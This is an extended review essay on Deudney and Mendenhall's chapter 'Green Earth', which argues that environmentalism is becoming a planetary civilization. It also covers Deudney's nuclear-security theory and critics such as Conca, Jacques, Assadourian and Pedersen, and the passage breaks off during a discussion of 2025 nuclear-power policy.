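# Deudney and Mendenhall's "Green Earth: The Emergence of Planetary Civilization"

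## The authors, the book and Deudney's earlier work on nuclear danger

"Green Earth: The Emergence of Planetary Civilization" is a chapter by the political scientists Daniel Deudney and Elizabeth Mendenhall in *New Earth Politics*, an essay collection published by MIT Press in 2016. Mendenhall summarizes its claim in the conference abstract, writing that environmental ideas, practices and institutions together form an emerging "green civilization" that extends from household habits to treaties and beliefs about humanity's place in the cosmos. Deudney had by then been writing for more than thirty years about what it means for politics to become "planetary", and he had developed the idea mainly by thinking about nuclear weapons.

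Deudney teaches at Johns Hopkins University. Before becoming an academic he worked in environmental policy, as an aide on energy and environment in the US Senate in the late 1970s and as a researcher at the Worldwatch Institute, an environmental think tank in Washington, in the early 1980s. In *Theory Talk #60*, an interview about his career, he traces his interests to a childhood on St Simons Island, off the coast of Georgia. In the late 1970s the US Navy dredged an estuary ten to fifteen miles from the island, where he had camped and fished, and built a base for Trident nuclear-missile submarines. He came to treat peace, arms control and care for the environment as one cause, which he calls "greenpeace".

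Mendenhall studies the law and governance of the oceans. She received her doctorate from Johns Hopkins in 2017, the year after the chapter came out, and is now an associate professor of marine affairs at the University of Rhode Island. According to a biography from the Mercatus Center, her research focuses on the Law of the Sea Convention, the main treaty on the rights and duties of states at sea, and she has written on plastic debris, artificial islands and sea-level rise. She has also written on missile submarines, so she shares Deudney's interest in nuclear issues.

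### The book and the Anthropocene

Nicholson and Jinnah (2016), the editors of *New Earth Politics*, asked their contributors what scholars should do with their energies, given the state of the environment. They requested a conversational style and some personal experience, and arranged the sixteen essays in eight pairs. Zelli (2017) observes in his review of the book that most pairs contain a sceptical account and a hopeful one. On teaching, for instance, Michael Maniates warns against exaggerated ambitions of teaching hope, while Karen Litfin describes contemplative methods for the classroom. In other pairs, the essays differ only in scope or in the route they recommend.

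Deudney and Mendenhall wrote the hopeful one of the book's two opening chapters. Ken Conca wrote the other, on the economic and political obstacles. Marien, in his *Book Review* of the volume, calls Deudney and Mendenhall's stance "conditional optimism". "Green Earth" therefore gives one side of an exchange, and Conca's chapter probably contains more of the doubts.

The book's subtitle is *Essays from the Anthropocene*. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen and the biologist Eugene Stoermer proposed the word "Anthropocene" in 2000 for a period in which human activity has become a main force shaping the Earth. Geologists have so far not accepted it as a formal unit of geological time. In October 2023, a working group that began in 2009 proposed an epoch starting around 1950, marked by plutonium from hydrogen-bomb tests in the sediment of Crawford Lake, Ontario. The responsible subcommission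 rejected the proposal in March 2024. The International Union of Geological Sciences, in *The Anthropocene* (2024), gave the count as four in favour, twelve against and three abstentions.

The critics objected that farming and early industry changed the planet long before 1950, that an epoch shorter than a human lifetime sits oddly among units that span thousands or millions of years, and that human effects began at different times in different places. In The Conversation article *The Anthropocene is not an epoch*, an ecologist who had resigned from the working group prefers to call the Anthropocene an "event", like the rise of oxygen in the ancient atmosphere. An event needs no single starting date. Sidik (2025), in *Anthropocene deserves official recognition, some experts maintain*, reported that several scientists from the losing side still want an epoch, but Granados Mateo (2026), in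 *What the Anthropocene rejection reveals about scientific cultures*, finds that no new proposal has won much support. The dispute does little to weaken a book of political essays, because the vote was about the rules for dividing rock strata, and the Union itself expects scientists, politicians and the public to go on using the word informally.

### *Whole Earth Security*

Nuclear weapons do not appear in the conference abstract of "Green Earth" or in the reviews by Zelli and Marien, though Marien does remark on nuclear power as a replacement for fossil fuels. Deudney makes his argument about nuclear weapons in other works, and nothing in these three accounts justifies reading it into the chapter. That argument does explain where his notion of the planetary comes from.

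*Whole Earth Security* (Deudney, 1983), a 96-page paper for Worldwatch, began with the history of war. Ocean-going ships, aircraft and then nuclear weapons each extended the reach of armed force, which he argued had reduced security. In the interview *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, Deudney (2016) counts the distinction between a global and a planetary era among the paper's lasting ideas. The global era began when people turned the world ocean into a highway, and it culminated in the early twentieth century with the railway, the telegraph, the submarine and the aeroplane. The planetary era began in the middle of that century, and he defines it by nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles, human activity in orbit and environmental problems of planetary scope.

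Deudney called the second idea the transparency revolution. As armed forces moved into the deep ocean, the upper atmosphere and orbit, governments paid for satellites, seismic sensors and underwater microphones that could map distant objects in real time. Deudney saw a danger in this, though many people welcomed it. Deterrence uses the threat of retaliation to keep either side from attacking first. It works only if some weapons survive the first attack, which in practice means weapons the enemy cannot find. Submarines could hide because seawater blocks light and radio waves. If the ocean became transparent too, neither side could be sure of being able to strike back. In the 2016 interview, he thought better computing and cheap underwater drones were making the ocean transparent.

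Thirdly, he sorted nuclear strategies by the kind of mistake that could start a war:

- Under mutually assured destruction (MAD), in which each side can destroy the other whoever shoots first, it would take a major political misjudgment.
- Under nuclear utilization theories (NUTS), which treat nuclear weapons as usable in battle, a major human error would be enough.
- Under "destruction-entrusted automatic devices" (DEAD), his own projection of what was coming, a machine malfunction would do it.

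Speed drives the sequence. A ballistic missile can reach any place on Earth in under an hour, which is too little time for people to deliberate properly, so states are tempted to hand the decision to machines.

Deudney proposed reducing the danger with the same equipment that had caused it. Satellites and sensors that find targets can also check whether a rival is keeping an agreement, and once governments can watch each other reliably, they have less need of the weapons. The magazine RAIN (1984) noted that this depends on a ban on weapons in space to protect the monitoring satellites. More generally, Deudney wanted the superpowers to limit their most destructive weapons and to neutralize the realms outside any state's territory, such as the high seas and orbit.

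Four decades later, Deudney (2024) restated the scheme with an analogy in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*. Realists, who see world politics as a contest among self-reliant states, often compare states to billiard balls, which collide without breaking. Deudney argues that nuclear weapons have made states as fragile as eggs, and that the remedy is an egg carton rather than one bigger billiard ball.

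Deudney proposes that all states declare their fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that every nuclear bomb needs) and stop making more plutonium. He estimates that the world's whole stock would about fill a high school gymnasium. States would dismantle their deployed weapons and keep only the means to rebuild them, at fortified sites that all the members could inspect, so that a state that decided to use the bomb would need months or years, rather than minutes, to be able to do so. Weapons laboratories would admit foreigners, and no single leader could order a launch. Schools would teach the effects of nuclear war. He even suggests that the members might occasionally set off a bomb together in some remote place, with the responsible officials sitting as close as is minimally safe. The reason for this odd idea is that people forget about weapons they never see.

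### *Bounding Power* and the case against a world state

The 1983 paper mainly set out a program. Deudney presented the general theory in *Bounding Power* (2007), where he argued that security has always required people to avoid two extremes at once: anarchy, which in this literature means the absence of any authority above the contending parties, and hierarchy, in which one party rules the rest. He calls the tradition behind this view "republican", in the old sense of government by mutual limits, and the founding of the United States is his pivotal case. He coined the word "negarchy" for the condition between the extremes. Inoguchi (2008), in his review of the book, explains negarchy as order that rests on mutual restraint.

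The size of the area that needs such an order depends on technology. Where weapons are weak and slow, mountains and seas provide some protection, so separate peoples can live without a common authority. As weapons grow in power and range, anarchy becomes deadly over a larger area. Nuclear weapons and missiles have extended that area to the whole Earth, since no state has the distance or the time to protect itself from the others.

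Deudney's 2024 chapter adds a second reason, the damage nuclear war would do to the atmosphere. In the 1970s scientists realized that large-scale nuclear explosions and the fires they start could destroy much of the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. In the 1980s they calculated that soot from burning cities would darken the sky and chill the interiors of the continents for at least several years, an effect known as nuclear winter. If these findings are right, a state that launched a large attack would ruin its own harvests even if no one retaliated. Deudney calls this "self assured destruction". He also points out that the US military had paid for much of the Earth science behind these findings, to track fallout and to operate in new environments. His nuclear and environmental arguments here rest on the same facts about the atmosphere.

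In the interview, Deudney argues that nuclear weapons make it necessary to leave anarchy, but that a world state cannot form in the usual ways. States used to form when one group overpowered its neighbours, but nuclear weapons make it easy to destroy an enemy and very hard to conquer one. States also formed against outside enemies, and the Earth as a whole has none. He argues that a world government need not be a world state. It could consist of restraints that states accept together and gradually tighten, while they cut the number of their weapons and slow down the means of using them.

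Deudney would not want a world state even if one were possible. *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, by Craig, a critic who does want one, sets out Deudney's reasons fairly. Governments, like wars, kill people in large numbers, and nobody could flee a tyranny that covered the Earth. Deudney also thinks a world state is unnecessary. Existing states need armies and central command partly because they face other states. A world government would face no other states, so its founders could deny it those powers from the start.

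Craig objects that the alternative would not hold. In his view, only a body with a monopoly of war-making weapons can reassure every state that the others have disarmed. His evidence is the American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. It would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors, under an agency dominated by the West, while the United States kept its bombs. Stalin would never have agreed, and Truman's government itself became unwilling to risk Soviet cheating. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff held that even a 99 per cent guarantee was too little. Craig argues that Russia or China would see a regime of mutual restraint today as American rule under another name and would refuse it.

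This is a serious objection, but the history of 1946 gives little support to Craig's solution either, since by his own account states would also refuse a world government that one of them dominated. That history does show how much reassurance a state wants before it gives up such a weapon, and Deudney's scheme has to provide that reassurance without a central enforcer.

Deudney can point out that governments banned most nuclear tests in 1963, kept nuclear weapons out of Antarctica, the seabed and orbit, and made deep cuts to their arsenals at the end of the Cold War, when the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev took up something close to Deudney's view. He concedes that much of this has broken down since about 2000, and he blames states for not persisting with arms control. That reply seems to concede most of Craig's argument, which was that states will not persist when nobody can make them.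 The union Deudney sketches in 2024 would have courts and hold leaders criminally liable, but it would also let members withdraw.

Inoguchi asked in 2008 how the world was supposed to make the transition without a great deal of violence, and he found no clear answer in the book. Deudney once thought the shock of a nuclear explosion in war might bring about reform. By 2016 he was less confident, and feared it might only lead to more arms racing and further use of nuclear weapons.

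### "New Earths": pictures of the planet

In the same year as "Green Earth", Deudney and Mendenhall published a companion chapter, "New Earths: Assessing Planetary Geographic Constructs", which opens a collection edited by van Munster and Sylvest, *The Politics of Globality since 1945*. The "constructs" are pictures of the Earth as a particular kind of place. People lived in small spaces for most of history and have acted on and mapped very large ones only in the last few centuries. They make sense of the new scale through images, and the images that matter most in politics describe what is wrong with the planet's situation. Deudney and Mendenhall argue that such descriptions always have political effects, because anyone who accepts one has already gone some way towards accepting a solution and a view of who should be in charge.

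The image of humanity in a boat can support an argument for shared government or one for guarded borders, depending on whether there is one boat or several. People who say that humanity is "all in the same boat" mean that everyone floats or sinks together, and it follows fairly naturally that the passengers need common rules and should not fire guns below deck. "Spaceship Earth" is a more technical version, with complicated machinery and a need for good navigation. The ecologist Garrett Hardin instead imagined many lifeboats adrift in a hostile sea. In the 1970s he concluded that the rich countries, whose boats had limited room, should refuse to give food aid and keep immigrants out.

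Each picture fits some dangers better than others. Hardin's depends on a boat being able to keep its supplies in and its neighbours' troubles out. This is roughly true of a store of grain, but not of soot from a nuclear war or of carbon dioxide, which mixes through the whole atmosphere wherever people burn the fuel. The single boat fits those dangers better, although it leaves open whether the passengers should appoint a captain, as Craig prefers, or restrain one another, as Deudney prefers.

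## The argument that environmentalism is becoming a civilization

In "New Earths", Deudney and Mendenhall argued that any description of the planet's situation favours some political solutions over others. "Green Earth" describes environmentalism itself, and Mendenhall says she hopes this description will counter the pessimism that has spread among environmentalists.

The chapter does not seem to be openly available, so a reader without the book must rely on three short accounts of its argument. The fullest is the abstract of an earlier paper with the same title, which Mendenhall submitted under her name alone to the European Consortium for Political Research, an association of political scientists. The others are two reviews of the book, in which Marien spends four sentences on the published chapter and Zelli part of one. The paper and the chapter may differ. For instance, Mendenhall mentions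 nationalism in her abstract but neither reviewer does, and only Marien mentions cities, industry and nuclear power.

"Green Earth" argues that environmentalism's seemingly separate causes together touch nearly every scale of life. Mendenhall thinks "civilization" is the best word for something with that range. Environmentalists who see it this way have less reason to despair, presumably because many efforts that look trivial one at a time are parts of something large.

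"Green Earth" describes existing environmental ideas, practices and institutions, interprets them as one whole, and forecasts that this whole may prevail. A reader could easily accept the description but reject the interpretation and the forecast.

### The parts

Environmental concern has produced very different kinds of activity. Dryzek's (2013) list in *The Politics of the Earth* includes green parties in government, Earth Days, world summits, books full of regulations, civil disobedience and sabotage. Saboteurs and the officials who draft emission limits probably don't see themselves as working together.

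Mendenhall arranges the elements of environmentalism by scale. The smallest are household habits, such as composting or turning down the heating. Next come local community and identity, then international institutions. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which governments phased out most of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is probably the most successful of these institutions. The largest elements are what she calls cosmological narratives, which tell people where they are and what their purpose is.

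Gaia theory is one such narrative. In the 1960s NASA hired the British chemist James Lovelock to design instruments for analysing the atmospheres of other planets, as part of its search for life on Mars. Litfin explains in *Gaia theory* that he noticed the Earth's air contains both oxygen and methane, which react with each other. They can persist together only if something keeps replacing them, at a rate of about two billion tons of oxygen and one billion tons of methane a year. Lovelock concluded that living things do this, and that they thereby regulate the planet's climate and chemistry. Litfin draws the political lesson that human institutions are parts of this larger system and have to fit it. She overstates the theory's support when she calls it broadly accepted. Scientists agree that life remade the atmosphere, but many doubt that it keeps the Earth habitable.

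The astrophysicist Adam Frank draws a similar lesson from other planets. Mars, Venus and Saturn's moon Titan have all gone through profound climate changes, and he thinks a lasting global civilization needs a new story that places the Earth among such worlds.

Marien names four strands in the published chapter: religion, economics, urbanism and industrial ecology. Under religion he lists both "the greening of religion" and "green religions". Rowe (2025), in *Future Directions for Religion and Environment*, makes much the same distinction between movements within the established faiths and a nature spirituality whose followers distrust institutions. Pope Francis's encyclical *Laudato Si'* (2015), which presents care for the Earth as a Christian duty, is an example of the greening of religion.

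The scholar Bron Taylor calls the other kind "dark green religion". In The Immanent Frame's *Civil earth religion versus religious nationalism*, he defines it by a deep feeling of belonging to nature and the beliefs that nature is sacred and that all life is related and interdependent. Its adherents include surfers, scientists and museum curators, and many of them believe in no god. Gaia appeals to the same feeling. According to Litfin, Lovelock was astonished to receive twice as many letters about religion as about science in response to his first book on Gaia.

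Deudney had written on this subject long before the chapter. Taylor reports that he coined the phrase "terrapolitan earth religion" for a shared reverence for the planet, which he thought could give emotional support to a federal constitution for the Earth. Deudney argued that nationalism rests on attachment to a place, and that the place could be the whole biosphere. He expected this loyalty to soften ordinary nationalism, because people who learn ecology learn how much they depend on one another. This may be what Mendenhall means when she writes that green civilization matters for nationalism. Garrett Hardin is an awkward case for Deudney's expectation, because he understood ecology well and still likened each rich country to a lifeboat that should not take on the poor.

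The economic strand ranges, in Marien's words, from anti-capitalism to "natural capitalism". At the anti-capitalist end, a writer in Truthout (2014) argues that carbon taxes and green jobs cannot prevent collapse while governments and companies keep pursuing growth. Natural capitalism, which Paul Hawken, Amory Lovins and Hunter Lovins popularized in a 1999 book, treats forests, soils and rivers as capital that businesses should maintain as they maintain machinery. New York City did something like this in the 1990s when it paid to protect the land around its reservoirs and so avoided building a filtration plant that would have cost billions of dollars.

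Herman Daly's steady-state economy, in which population and the stock of goods stop growing, falls somewhere between these positions. It too has critics on the green left. The *New Left Review* essay "Natural Geo-Engineering and Biodiversity" argues that the idea offers little to people who care about equality, and that a green economics should start from the scarcity of land.

Vauban, a district of Freiburg in Germany, is an example of green urbanism. Residents who own cars must generally keep them in garages at the edge of the neighbourhood, and most daily trips are short enough to walk or cycle. Industrial ecology treats factories like organisms that feed on one another's waste. At Kalundborg in Denmark, a power station has sent its surplus steam to a refinery and a drug manufacturer, and the gypsum from its smoke-cleaning equipment to a plasterboard factory.

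So the description is accurate, and it covers a great many people. By August 2016, Marien and his colleagues had counted over 1,500 organizations working on sustainability or security, though some of these focus mainly on human rights. Marien calls the organizations even more fragmented than the official environmental bodies, and found at least a hundred alliances and networks meant to overcome the fragmentation.

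### What the word "civilization" adds

A civilization includes a whole way of life, even the parts nobody chose, so the term covers more than a movement, an ideology or a policy program. Someone can join the environmental movement, share its beliefs and vote for its policies while living much as the neighbours do. A writer for BBVA OpenMind justifies the broader term by arguing that better technology and policy will keep falling behind as long as population growth, consumerism and expansionary capitalism continue, so the search for sustainability becomes a search for a new civilization.

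Scholars of world politics disagree about what a civilization is, and the chapter's thesis fits some definitions much better than others. In *The Clash of Civilizations?*, Huntington (1993) defined a civilization as the broadest cultural identity people have short of the one that separates humans from other species. On that definition a planetary civilization is close to a contradiction, since it would include everyone. Huntington also argued that people can choose and change sides in an ideological conflict, whereas their civilization is part of who they are. By this test environmentalism looks like an ideology, because people adopt it and abandon it.

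Cox (2000), in *Thinking about civilizations*, is more useful to Deudney and Mendenhall. He defines a civilization as a fit between people's material conditions, including their economy and politics, and the meanings they share. It shows in their common sense, which is what they take for granted about reality and proper behaviour, and most of them never think of themselves as belonging to it. He distinguishes civilizations partly by their cosmology, the shared notion of how humanity relates to nature. Mendenhall's range from household to cosmos matches this quite well.

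Cox also provides a precedent for a civilization without a territory. He borrows the idea of a "business civilization" from the political economist Susan Strange. This civilization spreads through business schools, financial journalism and bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, and cuts across the older civilizations. An Indian or Japanese executive of a multinational company may belong to two civilizations at once. A green civilization could likewise exist alongside older loyalties.

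Environmentalism would fit Cox's definition only if people came to take green ideas for granted. They already do with some, and nobody needs a philosophy of nature to object to lead in petrol. But most green practice still takes deliberate effort, and people who make the effort often call themselves environmentalists, which suggests that the ideas are not yet common sense. Material conditions are even further from matching green ideas, since fossil fuels still supply roughly four-fifths of the world's energy.

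Cox noticed the growing sense of unity with nature in 2000 but read it more cautiously, as one of several forces changing existing civilizations. Catholics, Chinese planners and Danish engineers may each be making their own tradition greener without joining a new civilization. Showing that Mendenhall's reading is better would require evidence that the parts of the proposed civilization support each other, for example that people who take up a green religion also change how they shop and vote, or that treaties alter what households regard as normal. Her abstract and the two reviews contain no such evidence. Her reading is still a reasonable proposal, particularly with the qualifier "emergent," but it is not yet an established finding.

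### The rival civilization

Mendenhall contrasts green civilization with a "scientific-technological civilization", whose programs for dealing with global environmental problems she believes are in decline. She does not define the term in her abstract, but it seems to mean a civilization whose people expect to solve their problems by extending their control over nature.

The theologian Max Stackhouse defended that expectation in religious terms. In *Can "Sustainability" Be Sustained?* (1994), he criticized John Cobb's ecological theology as pessimistic and nostalgic, and wanted people to use new technology to transform nature and build a "cosmopolitan civilization" that would serve everyone. Stackhouse, Deudney and Mendenhall all favor a planetary civilization, but Deudney and Mendenhall want it to adapt to nature rather than remake it.

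Some early greens rejected the existing order altogether. In the Breakthrough Institute's *The Education of an Ecomodernist*, a man who grew up in rural California in the 1970s recalls that he and his friends admired the local hippies and cultivated contempt for everything modern. He later became an ecomodernist, an environmentalist who looks to advanced technology to reduce human pressure on nature.

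The two civilizations are hard to separate in practice. Industrial ecology is a branch of engineering, Gaia theory came out of the space program, and climate scientists rely on satellites and large computers to monitor the planet. A green civilization would therefore inherit most of the science and much of the equipment of the civilization it challenged. It would have to differ in what people used them for and what limits they accepted, and environmentalists disagree about the limits.

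### Climate change and the case of nuclear power

Climate change has two roles in the argument, and they are in tension. In Mendenhall's abstract, it is a potential catalyst whose urgency might bring the scattered parts of environmentalism together. In the published chapter, according to Marien, it is becoming the "master" environmental problem, and environmentalists need to reassess their earlier programs in light of it. But this ranks other environmental problems below climate change, and people who have spent their lives working on one of them may not accept the ranking.

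Marien cites nuclear power as a program that needs reassessment. The environmentalists who opposed it had good reasons. A reactor accident can make a region uninhabitable for decades, as Chernobyl did in 1986, and some of the waste stays dangerous for many thousands of years. Reactors produce plutonium, and plants that enrich uranium for fuel can also enrich it for bombs. The industry also depended on big companies and state protection, which put off people who wanted small, local technology. Deudney had favored the alternatives to nuclear power. The Global Governance Forum's profile *Daniel Deudney* lists him as a co-author of the book *Renewable Energy* (1983).

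These reasons remain, but putting climate first changes what people weigh them against. Someone who fears a reactor accident above all will close reactors and may accept some coal in the meantime. That coal is the worse danger to someone who mainly fears warming, because carbon dioxide affects the climate everywhere and for centuries, while the worst effects of an accident fall mostly on one region. In 2014 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, estimated that a nuclear plant emits about 12 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour over its whole life, from mining to demolition, compared with about 820 grams for coal.

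Stewart Brand changed his mind for this reason. He had created the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a directory of tools and books for living self-sufficiently that sold millions of copies to the American counterculture. Carrington reports in *For Brand, a new shade of green* his later view that stopping global warming requires a shift to nuclear power and genetically modified food. In KQED's *An Hour with Stewart Brand* (2009), he largely accepted Lovelock's view that the Earth was heading for an equilibrium perhaps five degrees warmer. The catalogue's old motto was that people are as gods and might as well get good at it, and Brand (2009) changed "might as well" to "have to" in *We Are as Gods and Have to Get Good at It*. According to The Sun, two former leaders of Greenpeace agreed with him about nuclear power, but some of his friends and colleagues strongly resisted.

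The resisters can grant that climate comes first and still object to building reactors. The Panel's figure for wind power was about as low as its figure for nuclear, so the comparison with coal does not show which of the two to build. Reactors are expensive and often take a decade or more to finish, and governments might cut emissions sooner by spending the same money on wind, solar panels and insulation. Supporters reply that a grid also needs power on still, dark days. This dispute is about costs and engineering rather than the older question of whether nuclear power is acceptable at all.

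A policy program could hardly contain both sides of this quarrel, but a civilization could, since civilizations have always contained bitter disagreements. The word's breadth is useful but also a danger. If green civilization includes people who close reactors and people who build them, as well as people who want to abolish capitalism and people who want to extend it to forests, it is difficult to say what evidence would show that it doesn't exist.

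### The forecast

Deudney and Mendenhall make their argument cautiously. Marien's phrase "conditional optimism" refers to a wealth of ideas, practices and institutions that partly solve the environmental problem, and Zelli takes Deudney and Mendenhall to imply that the dawning civilization "may just be up to the challenge". Raskin is about as hopeful in *Journey to Earthland*. He believes growing interdependence has already bound humanity into one community of fate, and that a transition to a planetary civilization "remains possible". Raskin thinks this transition still lies ahead, whereas Deudney and Mendenhall think the new civilization has started to appear.

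Partial solutions are only weak evidence for the forecast, because they may remain partial. A crisis also does not always bring people together. Beddoe and colleagues (2009) list ancient civilizations that failed to adapt to a changing climate, including the Tiwanaku of the central Andes, whose farming collapsed about a thousand years ago during a long drought. People today have climate science to warn them, which the Tiwanaku lacked, but they also need institutions that can act on the warning. *A Systems Theory View of the Emerging Planetary Socio-ecological System* describes the present array of UN agencies, corporations and campaign groups as only "weakly developed".

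Whether the forecast comes true also depends partly on whether people believe it. Despair is common in environmental writing. Rupert Read and Samuel Alexander called a book of conversations *This civilisation is finished*, and Paul Wapner, in his own chapter of *New Earth Politics*, expects environmentalism to keep struggling from the margins. If such pessimism keeps people from acting, a more hopeful description could help bring about the civilization it describes. But it could also lead some people to do less by reassuring them that history is already going their way.

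## Whether such a civilization is emerging: critics and later evidence

Three other contributors to *New Earth Politics*, Ken Conca, Peter Jacques and Erik Assadourian, did not think history was moving in the environmentalists' favor. They looked at much the same movement as Deudney and Mendenhall and found it far too weak for its task. According to Zelli, the editors kept all the contributors in dialogue while they wrote, so Deudney and Mendenhall may well have known of these doubts. Neither reviewer reports that the two answered them.

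### Three critics in the same book

Conca thinks the environmental movement's usual strategies no longer work because the world has changed. Marien lists three changes: the complications of economic globalization, a missed opening in world politics, and the decline of a "sustaining middle class", meaning roughly the people who live decently without over-consuming. For example, environmentalists won many early victories by persuading national governments to regulate factories, but this works less well under globalization because owners can move their factories abroad. Conca wants the movement to rely more on environmental human rights and on managing risk.

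Deudney and Mendenhall could reply that Conca is writing about a movement's strategies, while their subject is wider. Neither the abstract nor the reviews attribute this reply to them. A campaign can fail in parliament while architects, engineers and priests go on changing how they work, and a campaign for environmental rights would itself belong to green civilization. This reply works for the first two changes but not for the third, because a civilization is supposed to be a way of life, and that way of life is shrinking if fewer people live modestly and comfortably.

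Jacques grants that environmental groups have had important effects, but argues that they have never become part of the structures that govern what he calls "market civilization", in which the interests of capital come before those of society and the Earth. Solutions are then limited to what the market can sell, such as a different car for a person who worries about the climate. His term is awkward for "Green Earth" because it implies that the world already has a civilization, and that it is a market one. Cox's "business civilization" was a similar idea.

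Mendenhall gives part of the reply herself. She calls green civilization "emergent" and describes it as a challenge to an existing order, so she doesn't have to show that it has taken control of anything yet. The rest of the reply has to be inferred. Deudney and Mendenhall could cite natural capitalism as a sign that environmental ideas have entered the market's own structures, though Jacques would probably see it as a sign that the market has absorbed those ideas.

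Jacques's argument is stronger because the commercial reason for protecting nature can disappear. New York City, for example, would have had no commercial reason to protect the land around its reservoirs if a filtration plant had been cheap enough.

Assadourian is the harshest of the three. According to Marien, he calls the most likely future planet "Venus Junior" and compares present civilization to a cancer that even the best environmental work only slows. He wants the environmental movement to become a bolder political force, a missionary religion, or preferably both. Zelli describes the pairing of Jacques with Assadourian as a meeting of critical and optimistic outlooks, but if Assadourian is meant to be the optimist, the label fits him only in an unusual sense.

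He had explained his reasoning in *Building an Enduring Environmental Movement* (2013), a Worldwatch chapter. He argues that environmentalists only respond to individual threats. They stop a dam or reduce a pollutant, and the growing economy produces another. He also objects to how they are funded. Some conservation groups take money from large polluters, and most environmental organizations rely on donations from people and foundations whose wealth depends on economic growth. If these organizations succeeded in building an economy that did not grow, their income would probably fall. He includes his own employer in this criticism, the Worldwatch Institute, where Deudney had worked three decades earlier.

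Assadourian is interested in missionary religions because they help people first and win converts along the way. An informal survey of Kibera, a huge slum in Nairobi, found that nearly half of its roughly 250 schools were religious. He could find none that taught an ecological philosophy. He compares Mormon missionaries, who give two years to the work, with environmental canvassers, whose managers tell them to collect a donation and hurry to the next door. In a shorter essay, MAHB's *Environmentalists can learn a lot from the successes of missionary religious movements*, he proposes a non-profit payday lender that would teach its clients to escape both debt and consumerism. He suspects it is already too late for a gentle transition, so these communities would also have to teach their members to grow food, sew and develop other skills for surviving centuries of severe hardship.

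Assadourian wants an ethics, a cosmology and an account of humanity's purpose. Deudney and Mendenhall could answer that much of this already exists, since they include cosmological narratives and green religions in their description of green civilization. This reply to Assadourian is reconstructed from their chapter.

It meets only half of his demand. He also wants institutions that teach children and treat the sick, and followers of nature spirituality tend to distrust institutions. The established churches already run schools and hospitals. The thesis depends more on whether *Laudato Si'* has changed what happens in them than on how many people revere nature.

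### Pedersen's planetarism

All three critics ask whether environmentalists are strong enough. The political theorist Stefan Pedersen instead raises the possibility that people are trying to build a planetary order out of the wrong units. He set out his alternative, "planetarism", in an article in *Globalizations*, published online in 2020 and in print in 2021.

Pedersen argues that internationalism, which most people who dislike nationalism see as the cure, is only a modified nationalism, because an international body has nations as its members and so keeps the nation at its core. One of his examples is Jo Leinen and Andreas Bummel's proposal for a world parliament. The parliament is meant for humanity, but people would still be represented by country, with each country sending at least two delegates. He concludes that many cosmopolitans are building on the same divisive foundation that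 led to the world wars.

Bendik-Keymer (2020), in *"Planetarity," "Planetarism," and the Interpersonal*, describes Pedersen's alternative, planetarism. It starts from the question of how people can govern themselves so that their exchanges with the Earth remain sustainable for them and for other life. The answer can cut across national territories, and the result would be a "planetary polity".

Pedersen includes "Green Earth" in the article's list of references, which shows that he knew of the chapter and thought it relevant. The evidence does not suggest that he took the idea of a planetary civilization from it. None of the article's notes discusses the chapter, and his doctoral thesis (Pedersen 2015), from a year before the chapter came out, already has the heading "Planetarism" after nationalism and globalism.

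The two positions also conflict. Mendenhall counts international institutions among the elements of green civilization, and the nuclear union that Deudney prefers to a world state would have states as its members. By Pedersen's standard, both are compromises with nationalism. But the Montreal Protocol, an agreement among national governments, worked, so at least some planetary problems can be solved while people still think in terms of nations.

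Drawing on the literary theorist Gayatri Spivak, Bendik-Keymer also worries that planetarism could become a way of sorting people into planetary and non-planetary. People understand and inhabit the Earth in very many ways, and somebody has to decide which of these count as properly "planetary". Green civilization carries the same risk, although the category is already broad enough to include Catholics, surfers and reactor engineers, so it is not very likely to exclude anyone.

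Nationalism may even help cut emissions. The Berggruen Institute's *planetary realism* calls it paradoxical that the effort to limit climate change "has become the province of renewed nationalism", as governments adopt industrial policies for green energy. In *Green Nationalism*, Gardels thinks this nationalism is at odds with the planet's needs but might still offer a way forward. If he is right, emissions could fall a long way without any shared civilization, so falling emissions would be poor evidence that one exists.

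### Four cases from 2025 and 2026

Mendenhall's abstract sets no numerical threshold at which a green civilization would count as having emerged, and neither reviewer mentions one in the chapter. The test used here, why people acted in each case, is therefore not Deudney and Mendenhall's, and they might object to it. Shared beliefs are easiest to see when acting on them requires some sacrifice. If governments and companies would have done the same thing for money or security, the case provides little evidence of a common civilization, even if the result is welcome.

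**Renewable electricity and emissions.** In the first half of 2025, renewables overtook coal as a source of the world's electricity, though each supplied roughly a third. The effect on emissions is still small. According to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, carbon dioxide from fossil fuels will fall by 0.4 per cent this year, to 38.2 billion tonnes. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles are meeting two thirds of the growth in energy demand.

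Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) links the fall partly to the conflict in Iran, which has cut oil use. Emissions from oil are set to drop by 1.9 per cent, while those from coal rise by 0.6 per cent. Oil accounts for about a third of fossil emissions, so the total would have risen slightly if oil use had held steady.

Emissions from forests and peatlands then cancel the gain. Land-use change will add 5.1 billion tonnes, more than last year, partly because of peat fires in Southeast Asia. That brings the total to 43.3 billion tonnes, up from 42.8 billion. Katz-Rosene (2026) notes in *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before* that this would be the highest total of any year. The longer trend is better, with total emissions growing by 0.3 per cent a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7 per cent in the decade before.

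Most of this reflects separate national and commercial interests. China accounts for half of the emissions avoided worldwide through renewable energy and electric vehicles, and for 32 per cent of all fossil emissions. It imports most of its oil and exports solar panels, batteries and cars, so it has good reasons for its policy that are unrelated to reverence for the Earth. Pakistani households bought many Chinese solar panels because grid power was expensive and unreliable.

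Deudney and Mendenhall could answer with Cox's definition of a civilization as a combination of material conditions and shared meanings. Material conditions are changing quickly, and shared meanings might follow. For example, people who grow up with electric cars might come to find petrol fumes disgusting. The figures cannot yet confirm this prediction.

**Government support for nuclear power.** The chapter called for environmentalists to reassess nuclear power in light of climate change, and governments, at least, have done so. At the 2023 UN climate conference, more than twenty countries pledged to work towards tripling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050, and more than thirty had done so by the end of 2025. Belgium's parliament repealed its nuclear phase-out law in May 2025. That month, President Trump signed an executive order that aims to raise American capacity from about 100 gigawatts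 to 400 by 2050.

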